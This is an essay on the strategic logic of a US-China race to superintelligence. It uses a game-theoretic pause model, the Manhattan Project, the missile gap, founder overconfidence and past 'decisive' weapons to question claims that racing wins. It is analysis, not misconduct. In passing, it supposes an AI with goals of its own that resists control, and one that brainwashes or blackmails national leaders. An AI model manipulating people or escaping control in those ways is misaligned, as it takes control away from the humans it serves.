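Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a country would choose to pause out of self-interest. They assume that pausing is completely safe, while racing makes a country faster but gives it a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Four quantities then decide what each country does:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. Racing instead of pausing is worth 0.15 on the same scale.
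- *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe to each country, measured against the value of a safe win.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small advantage in capability almost guarantees victory. When it is high, the weaker side has a reasonable chance.

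If both countries pause or both race, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Let *L* be a country's chance of losing in that case. If its rival pauses, the country will pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1.

If its rival races, the country will still pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1.

Two equally capable countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 will both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, which is the trust dilemma again. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause is easier to agree on when second place is more bearable.

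A clear lead creates a different problem. If Δ is 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. Its rival keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. So if a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses while its rival races. Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead so that it could spend part of it on safety. In this model, a lead does make the leader more careful, but it also gives its rival more reason to gamble.

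Roussel and colleagues also conclude that countries are encouraged to race when they are confident that superintelligence is feasible. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds for two equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A pause becomes more attractive because neither country can be sure it would win by sprinting.

The result is sound, but σ is an odd measure of feasibility because the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, which rules out the possibility that nobody succeeds. The result actually shows that countries race harder when they are confident that a small advantage will decide who wins. Confidence in feasibility should have the same effect for a simpler reason: a government that doubts superintelligence is possible won't want to spend a fortune on racing to build it.

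An AI catastrophe would harm both countries in the race and others that never joined it. In a war, leaders can often expect other people to die rather than themselves. People who might die in an AI catastrophe have a stronger reason to estimate the risk honestly, but most of them have no say in the decision, and nothing obliges a company or a government to listen to their doubts. Either effect could be stronger.

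The practical question is how bad and how likely governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think that concern is growing, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a declaration about AI risks that 28 countries signed in 2023. But much of their evidence of government action dates from 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and Trump has dismissed similar warnings.

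A small change to the model shows how much overconfidence about control could matter. Suppose a government thinks racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe when the true risk is 15%, with everything else unchanged. With two equal countries, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, it would join a rival's pause only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 6.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it knew the true risk, that threshold would be 1.6 times. A government that thought a catastrophe was four times as bad would therefore race against a paused rival, although given the true risk it would do better to pause too.

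## Earlier technology races and new firms as closer comparisons

Wars may be the wrong comparison for an AI race, because a company working on superintelligence is trying to build something before a rival does. Governments did the same with the atomic bomb, and founders do something similar when they enter a crowded market. If people in those contests judged their chances well, then using overconfidence before wars as a guide would make us discount AI developers' confidence too much.

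### Racing a rival that had dropped out

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom. Several physicists who later worked on the Manhattan Project had fled the Nazis, and they believed they were racing Hitler to build the bomb.

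For most of the Second World War, the United States and Germany were not racing to build an atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) recounts that Germany decided in June 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. US spending on the Manhattan Project later peaked at 0.4% of national income in a single year.

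The scientists had good reason to start work on the bomb, as Belfield accepts. They couldn't know what German laboratories were doing, and even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was worth a great effort to avoid. Continuing after better information arrived is harder to defend. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned. He was the only scientist who did, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling the others why. One of Belfield's readers adds that Rotblat's colleagues had access to the same information.

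The physicists at Los Alamos were conscientious people, and almost all of them carried on after their main reason for starting had gone. By then they had another reason, the war with Japan, but a company with investors and rivals will also be able to find one. This is discouraging for Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

### How long the monopoly would last

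The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, about three and a half years after the project began in earnest. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, says no country has built one faster since. Americans then wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would take to catch up, and the book describes what they expected.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
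|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilárd | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably nearer 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| The CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

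The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Szilárd's forecast of when it would do so was off by about two years, and Groves's by more than ten. President Truman had thought the Soviets would never build one.

Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on the list, and Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts. One of Groves's secrets was that America and its allies had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. That slowed the Soviets down, but uranium was much more common than people thought, and Soviet prospectors went looking for it.

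Groves also consulted the companies that had built his factories. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a call in May 1945 in which an official at the chemical company DuPont told Groves that Soviet workers had let machinery "pound itself to death". The official said the Soviets wouldn't live long enough to build a plant like DuPont's, even with the American blueprints. Three years later Groves told the public that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if America sent them the complete plans. By then, spies inside the Manhattan Project had given the Soviets much of the plans.

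Houghton thinks Groves assumed that the Soviets would have to do everything the American way. But Stalin could take factories from Eastern Europe and starve the civilian economy to pay for the bomb. The physicists' forecasts were better partly by luck. They thought physics was the main obstacle, but Gordin says the industrial problems that worried Groves delayed the Soviets most. Many people also kept saying the Soviet bomb was "five years" away in 1945, 1947 and 1949, as if no time had passed.

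Groves's reasoning resembles the argument that China will stay behind in AI because it is short of advanced chips. He was right about the Soviet uranium shortage but wrong about how much delay it would cause. Anthropic has been more careful, allowing for smuggling and copying and hoping for a lead of one or two years rather than twenty. But that lead still depends on a determined rival failing to find a way around a shortage.

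### What the monopoly bought

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, but the four-year monopoly that followed gave the United States much less power over the Soviet Union than one might expect. America had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, blockaded West Berlin and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

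America's nuclear monopoly may have had benefits that are hard to observe. Without it, Stalin might have pushed further west, and it may be part of why Soviet forces didn't shoot down the planes that supplied Berlin. American leaders also chose not to use the threat of destruction to make the Soviet Union give up its own programme, although a few prominent people wanted them to. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the same lead. The case is therefore ambiguous evidence of how much power a lead can give, but it is good evidence of what a democracy does with one, which matters because American advocates of racing usually assume that a democracy would win.

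The Lowy Institute argues that Chinese developers would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, so America could no more keep a monopoly on it than on the bomb, unless the advantage were immediately decisive. That exception matters because a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, might improve itself and lengthen its owner's lead every month. People who expect this will think the Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a poor guide to AI. But they are relying on a prediction about self-improvement, and Groves's prediction about Soviet industry also looked solid to the best-informed people before it proved wrong.

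The physicists did well at controlling their technology. Some had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954, though, an American hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers expected, and the fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. AI may be harder to control, because it is less well understood than the physics was and, unlike a bomb, could have goals of its own.

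People still disagree about whether the consequences were acceptable. America's lead gave way to an arms race in which each side could destroy the other, and Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between 1/3 and even". Belfield thinks the wartime sprint may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Without it, they might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to limit them would have been more likely. This is guesswork, but nobody in 1942 seems to have considered that getting the bomb sooner could make such an agreement harder to reach.

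Countries in other races also did better at the race itself than at the larger aim behind it. Britain built more modern battleships than Germany before 1914, but the two countries still went to war. In 1961 Kennedy promised to put a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and America did it with five months to spare. The Moon landing is the best case for confidence because the goal was clear and no rival could undo the achievement afterwards, although the Soviet Union had beaten America to the first satellite and the first person in space.

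Technology races therefore give less reason than wars do to doubt a claim that one will finish first, at least when a rich country with a head start makes it. They don't give less reason to doubt that the lead will be decisive. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon yet built, for four years, but it still couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

### The missile gap

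In the late 1950s American experts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. It had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before America's first success, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly by 1959. That might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the research organisation RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect.

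In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he was bluffing. The American build-up didn't slow after the new estimate, which was so secret that few people learned of it.

The Air Force was the only institution that correctly predicted the date of the Soviet bomb, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises Gordin's book on the subject. Gordin suggests that the Air Force favoured an early date because it would deliver nuclear weapons, while the Navy favoured a late one because it feared becoming irrelevant. Ten years later the Air Force gave another alarming estimate, which was badly wrong. Its success in 1949 may have owed more to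 its interests than to its skill. American AI companies also have an interest in how threatening China looks, so one correct warning from them wouldn't show that the next is reliable.

Belfield also describes a "bomber gap" earlier in the 1950s, when Americans greatly overestimated how many long-range bombers the Soviets had. One reader objected that he had relied on cases that fit his argument and only briefly mentioned the Soviet atomic bomb, which came sooner than most Americans expected. Belfield agreed that he hadn't shown whether overestimating or underestimating rivals is more common, and said he meant the stories as a warning. The cases show well-informed people being too sure of their estimates, whether those were too high or too low, but they don't show that countries usually exaggerate their rivals' progress.

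### Whether China is racing

Someone who wrongly believes that a rival is racing may still finish first, and quite easily, but will have risked catastrophe to beat someone who wasn't trying to win. The argument that racing is the lesser evil depends on the rival actually racing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are pursuing superintelligence while China puts its long-term development first. He also worked on the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which points out that China's main AI strategy, AI+, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AI+ is about using AI in factories, laboratories and services. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths"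 for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need.

Transformer also describes who gains from talk of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. The claim could be both self-serving and true, but nine years later there is still no public sign of that project.

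More recently, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts in September for *How China Thinks About AI* and found that people were becoming less sure that China isn't pursuing AGI. A leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in May showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who follows Chinese technology, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. In November, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

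These accounts are compatible if Chinese companies are racing and their government isn't. Germany also had scientists working on uranium after 1942, and the Americans mistook this modest research effort for a national sprint. An important difference is that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, whereas Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones, according to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, though the newspaper has an obvious reason to favour a low figure. China could be this close without a national sprint, and its government could still decide to start one.

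Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as "fast followers" who can build on American work, including work on safety. Such companies could keep the American lead short, but they may be neither able nor willing to take dangerous steps first. If so, the United States has more room to slow down than Trump or Amodei has assumed, although a follower might keep advancing on its own once it had caught up.

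Chinese leaders' views are mixed. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks Beijing would be happy for America to slow down but doesn't intend to do so itself. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, but it didn't call for a slowdown. A few days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The two countries had already agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence, as Stan (2026) describes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. None of this rules out a secret programme. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, unusual movements of computing power and hidden government spending.

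The belief that a rival is racing can also be self-fulfilling. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned early on that talk of a race carried dangers separate from those of an actual race. Belfield gives the example of biological weapons. The United States gave up its weapons after 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were cheating and, partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

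### Why founders enter crowded markets

Most people building advanced AI work for companies, so how well founders judge their chances is also relevant. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. 81% put their own chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% gave a typical business like theirs at least a 7 in 10 chance. Poorly prepared owners were as hopeful as the others.

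About half of new American businesses close within five years, so many of these owners were probably too hopeful. The comparison is rough, because some owners close successful businesses, and people who have just put their savings into a shop may exaggerate its prospects to reassure themselves. The gap between the chances owners gave themselves and those they gave similar businesses is stronger evidence of overconfidence, since most owners can't have better prospects than the typical owner.

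The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo looked for the same gap in a laboratory, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, 12 to 16 people decided privately whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. Anyone who stayed out neither won nor lost money. The entrants who ranked high enough to fit shared $50, with higher ranks getting more, and each of the rest lost $10. If nine people entered a market with room for four, the other five lost $50 in total, which cancelled out the winners' gains. With a tenth entrant, the group would lose $10 overall.

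In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others the ranking depended on how well the players did on a quiz or a set of puzzles, which they took after all the rounds. More people entered when skill decided the ranking. Camerer and Lovallo paid the players to predict how many would enter, and the players predicted fairly well, so the crowd didn't surprise them. Many expected the entrants to lose money overall but thought they would be among the winners.

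The effect was much stronger in groups who had volunteered after hearing they could earn money by being good at sports or current affairs trivia. In the rounds that depended on skill, these entrants lost money on average. They knew they were better than most people at trivia, but seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this "reference group neglect".

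The stakes were small, and excess entry isn't universal. When Don Moore and Daylian Cain ran a similar game with easy and hard quizzes, people were much keener to enter when the quiz was easy. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people rank themselves too low on hard tasks. Too few companies might try to control a superintelligence, since doing so looks extremely hard, but that depends on whether founders find it hard, and those who do are more likely to stay out.

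### Companies founded to be safer

Four well-known AI companies began with a claim to be a better or safer builder than the ones that already existed.

| Company | Founded | Founders | Why they expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others | As a non-profit, it could put the benefit of humanity ahead of financial returns |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei | It would make safety research central to building AI |
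| xAI | 2023 | Musk and researchers from several AI companies | An AI that seeks the truth would find people interesting and want to preserve them |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two others | With a single product, it would face no commercial pressure to rush |

Before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly coming, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer recounts that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's speed later left to found Anthropic. Musk and Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI, also went on to start rivals to it.

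At most one of these companies can be the safest, so if they all believed they were, at least three were wrong. Some weaker claims could all be true, such as that Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence are each safer than OpenAI, and that OpenAI is safer than Google. Founding statements are also partly advertising, so we can't infer from them exactly what the founders believed.

Still, these founders resemble Camerer and Lovallo's trivia experts. Each had reason to think they cared more about safety than the average person in the industry. But they were competing against others who had started companies for the same reason, so caring more than average gave them less of an edge than they might have thought. This is another reason to discount any company's claim that the race will be safer if it wins. Wars provide less evidence on this point, since generals seldom claim to attack in order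 to make a war safer.

A new company also changes the race it joins. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding teams made a disaster more likely, so even a newcomer safer than its rivals can add to the danger by pushing them to hurry. It can also do good in ways the model leaves out. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. It is hard to say which effect has been larger.

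OpenAI and Anthropic have done far better commercially than the typical new business, so a forecast based on how new businesses usually do would have been too low. Their success is evidence that they can build and sell powerful AI, but not that they can control a superintelligence, and it has given them more to lose by stopping. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. It is still competing with Anthropic. To keep the promise, OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival was both close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve their help. People who founded a company to be the better builder are unlikely to reach that conclusion easily.

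## New weapons that were expected to bring quick victory

Building superintelligence first would settle little between countries unless the winner could turn its lead into power over its rivals. Generals and inventors have promised such power from new weapons for at least a century. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, writes in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that aggressors often start wars because they have a theory of rapid and fairly easy victory, and that a new technology is often part of the theory. In 1914 German leaders counted on their railways and arms factories to beat France quickly so that the army could turn on Russia, but they lost after four years. O'Hanlon worries that AI could tempt a government in the same way, perhaps by seeming to offer a quick way to eliminate an enemy's leaders.

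### Bombing people into surrender

Giulio Douhet, an Italian army officer, wanted future wars to avoid the stalemate of the First World War. According to Classics of Strategy, he promised in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that air power would end wars quickly and decisively. Douhet thought machine guns and poison gas had made ground attacks futile, but aircraft could fly over the armies and strike cities. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints, he predicted that normal life would become impossible and the people "would rise up and demand an end to the war". He expected that the army would only have to deal with any remaining resistance.

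People had reason to take Douhet seriously. A military court had jailed him in 1916 for criticizing the Italian army's leadership, and a disastrous defeat the next year showed that his criticism was justified.

German bombers killed more than 40,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, but the British didn't rise up. Allied bombers then did far worse to Germany. President Roosevelt ordered a study of what the Allied bombing had achieved. The study had a staff of 350 officers, 500 enlisted personnel and 300 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009).

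The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, published in September 1945, estimated that bombing had killed about 305,000 German civilians. It found that morale had fallen, but people kept working as long as they had the means to. Douhet hadn't taken into account that people in a police state can't safely ask for peace, even if they want it.

German factories also made more weapons. The German air force received 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, despite heavy raids on the factories. German industry had spare capacity, and managers moved production to smaller sites that were harder to find and destroy. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* counts this dispersal among the most important effects of the bombing.

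The Survey still concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. From the spring of 1944 bombers attacked the plants that made synthetic fuel, and their monthly output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Attacks on railways then cut the dispersed factories off from one another. So bombing did a lot to win the war, but it took years, and tens of thousands of airmen died. It worked alongside huge armies, and mainly by depriving the German forces of fuel and transport rather than by making civilians revolt.

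### The V-weapons

Hitler hoped to break British morale with the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft packed with explosives, and the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Speer recalled in his memoirs that Hitler watched a film of a V-2 launch in July 1943 and told him the missile could decide the war.

The first V-1s fell on London in June 1944. The British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast and equipped them with radar and shells that exploded when they came near a target. By the end of August, the guns, fighter aircraft and balloons were stopping most of the V-1s. British intelligence also had double agents send false reports of where the bombs were landing, so that the Germans would aim short of central London.

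Nobody could shoot down a V-2, which fell faster than sound. But each one carried only about a tonne of explosives and could hardly hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany couldn't build enough of them. The V-1 and V-2 killed about 9,000 people in Britain, far fewer than ordinary bombers had killed there. Two US Air Force officers, Adam Satterfield and Christopher Grimm, note in *No, AI will not win the next war*, an article in The Hill, that some historians consider the programme a strategic mistake because it took resources from more useful weapons.

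Hitler was wrong about the V-2, but long-range missiles did transform relations between the great powers about fifteen years later, once they could carry nuclear warheads. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common life cycle in which people overrate a technology at first and may underrate it after it has improved. Later promises about a weapon may therefore prove right even if early ones failed. But a government that relies on an early version for its safety may fall before the weapon improves.

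### Precision weapons and Iraq

In the 1990s American officers and analysts wrote of a "revolution in military affairs". Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, argued that sensors, computers and precise weapons would let commanders see almost everything on a large battlefield and destroy what they saw. In *Shock and Awe* (1996), the defence analysts Harlan Ullman and James Wade described how an attacker with such technology could end a war quickly by striking so fast and accurately that the enemy felt resistance was hopeless. They wanted to reproduce, without nuclear weapons, the effect that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had on Japan.

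O'Hanlon writes that the Bush administration hoped "shock and awe" would make the 2003 invasion of Iraq a "cakewalk". American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, close to what the theory had predicted. But Saddam Hussein's government fell because an army drove into its capital, not because the bombing had persuaded it to give up. Human Rights Watch later examined 50 air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders and found that none had hit its intended target. The weapons were precise, but they were aimed using imprecise information about where the leaders were.

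The insurgents who fought on gave American aircraft far fewer targets because they lived among civilians and made roadside bombs from old artillery shells. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) observes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan even though it did not lack military strength. Iran's government likewise survived the killing of its supreme leader in 2026.

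Rivals also copy weapons that work. Satterfield and Grimm describe how the United States developed precision weapons and stealth in the 1970s and 1980s to offset larger Soviet forces. By 2016 the Pentagon was looking for a new "offset", and China now has enough accurate missiles to threaten American bases in the western Pacific. In Ukraine, each side has copied the other's weapons and developed countermeasures within months. Weisiger describes how both sides responded with jamming equipment and plain netting when drones became important.

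### When victory did come quickly

A list of disappointing weapons is a biased sample, since it leaves out the ones that worked. Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940, when many people expected another long war. Yet the Germans had fewer tanks than the Allies, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. The Germans won by concentrating their tanks, supporting them closely from the air and attacking through the Ardennes forest, where the Allies didn't expect them. Weisiger adds that this was a huge gamble, because the French and British could have cut off the advancing army if they had reacted sooner. He argues that an AI could perhaps have told the German generals that this was their best gamble, but the attack would still have been risky.

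O'Hanlon thinks the victory made Hitler so overconfident in German technology and skill that he sent his army into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces matters more than their equipment. Soldiers survive modern firepower by spreading out, hiding and moving in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Defenders also need depth and reserves, so that an attacker who breaks through one line meets another. An army that does all this well can offset much of an opponent's technical advantage.

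Two of Biddle's cases show that skill can outweigh equipment. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines in France without any great technical advantage, because they had learned better ways to attack. In July 1944, near Caen, the British had far more tanks and almost complete control of the air, but they failed to break through a deep German defence.

The 1991 Gulf War seems like the best evidence against Biddle. After more than five weeks of bombing, an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost fewer than one in every 3,000 of its soldiers. Biddle accepts that technology mattered, but he argues that the technology was so devastating because the Iraqis made bad mistakes. Some tank crews hid behind piles of loose sand, which showed the Americans where they were and couldn't stop a shell. US marines with much older tanks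 also suffered few losses. In simulations of one tank battle that Biddle examined, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis corrected their mistakes or the Americans fought without their advanced equipment.

The Gulf War was still a quick victory that achieved its stated aim of liberating Kuwait. Having such a limited aim helped. The coalition did not try to govern Iraq, and Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years.

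Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombings of August 1945, and historians disagree about why. Some think the bombs gave Emperor Hirohito and the ministers who wanted peace the argument they needed. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet declaration of war two days after Hiroshima, which ended Japan's hope that Stalin would help negotiate better terms. Hirohito's statements support both views. He told the public about "a new and most cruel bomb", but his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb.

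The Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by November 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Many historians think this conclusion was too strong. The bombs probably had some effect on the timing, but Japan was also beaten, under blockade and unable to strike back at the United States. A nuclear-armed rival in an AI race would be in a very different position.

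The technical gap was much wider in some colonial wars. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 men in a morning and lost about 50 of their own. The victory let Britain run the country for more than half a century. But the same Mahdist movement had destroyed an Egyptian army in 1883 and taken Khartoum in 1885, and the British had to build a railway across the desert before they could return in strength. Wide gaps can also close. In 1896 Ethiopia used modern rifles and artillery it had bought from Europeans, including the Italians, to defeat an Italian army at Adwa.

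Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a suggestion that the only country with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The Spanish had steel, guns and horses, but the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520. The Spanish took the city the following year with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies, so superior technology was only part of the reason they won.

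### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

China could destroy American cities even if it lost every battle, so an AI lead would be decisive against China only if it removed that threat. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail that an AI lead might do this. He says that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible in principle but far too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The table shows how an attacker might use this advantage and how the defender might respond.

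| What the attacker needs | How an AI lead might help | How the defender might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Radar and laser satellites spot them, and underwater drones follow them | Send out drones that imitate submarines, or patrol in large inland lakes |
| Find mobile launchers | Radar satellites watch them almost continuously | Build decoys and more launchers, and hide warheads |
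| Delay retaliation | Cyberattacks confuse warning and command systems | Disconnect the systems from other networks and use codes printed on paper |
| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors wait in orbit | Use decoys, missiles that change course, nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs |

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of stopping it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side that builds missiles wins the spending contest. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the side that builds interceptors would win instead.

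Pimpale's own figures don't support such a large fall. Cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, whereas a tenfold cut would only bring it down to the cost of the missile. Even the tenfold cut is doubtful. At two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for about half to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, the cost of making and launching things would have to fall by another 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies in effect that much of the production cost is also desk work. For instance, a device that helps a satellite measure its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

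James Fearon, whose theory of rational war appeared earlier, thinks that countermeasures would defeat schemes like these. He argues in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country with much better AI could still lose such a confrontation to one that cared more about the outcome.

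A disarming strike would need thousands of things to go right at once. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance per launcher, this rises to about 90%, and missile defences might stop whatever the surviving launchers fired. But Fearon points out that nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so nobody could know whether the chance per launcher was 99.9% or 90%. If it was 90%, the attacker would have almost no chance of destroying them all. A single mistake, such as a decoy that fooled every sensor, could also make many of the attacks fail together.

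Fearon's case is strong on physical hiding places and weaker on cyberattacks. He and Weisiger rely heavily on the air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm is thought to have crossed an air gap in Iran on a portable drive. Still, Stuxnet only delayed the Iranians, and an attacker who disabled a rival's missiles for a few days would have to destroy them before the rival repaired the damage. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he thinks such near-universal mind control is fanciful. Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others. The paper makes AI persuasion harder to dismiss, though winning an argument is much easier than getting a general to surrender his missiles.

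AI would also help people hide things. Modern War Institute notes that Russia and Ukraine already deploy many decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and that better AI could also fake satellite images. Biddle's *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (2002) gives an earlier example of effective hiding. American forces studied a small Afghan valley intensively before attacking it in March 2002, but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions there before their troops ran into them.

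Rendall and colleagues think people can't say much about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent, and that speculating about it might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They are right that Fearon could be wrong for reasons nobody can yet imagine, and his list of countermeasures doesn't prove that they would all work. But their reply also undermines the confident case for racing, because it implies that nobody can promise a superintelligence would disarm China.

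The attempt could be dangerous even if it failed. Pimpale expects rivals to respond before the satellites and interceptors are ready by building more weapons, relying more on launching at the first warning, and targeting the leader's AI industry. He thinks a treaty could limit such systems but the leading country would have little reason to sign one.

### Is superintelligence different?

A superintelligence differs in kind from a bomber or a missile because it could respond to each countermeasure with a new weapon. Douhet's aircraft couldn't redesign themselves when the defenders got radar. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, the lead of one to two years that Anthropic hopes for would equal ten to twenty years of ordinary progress, several times longer than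 the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

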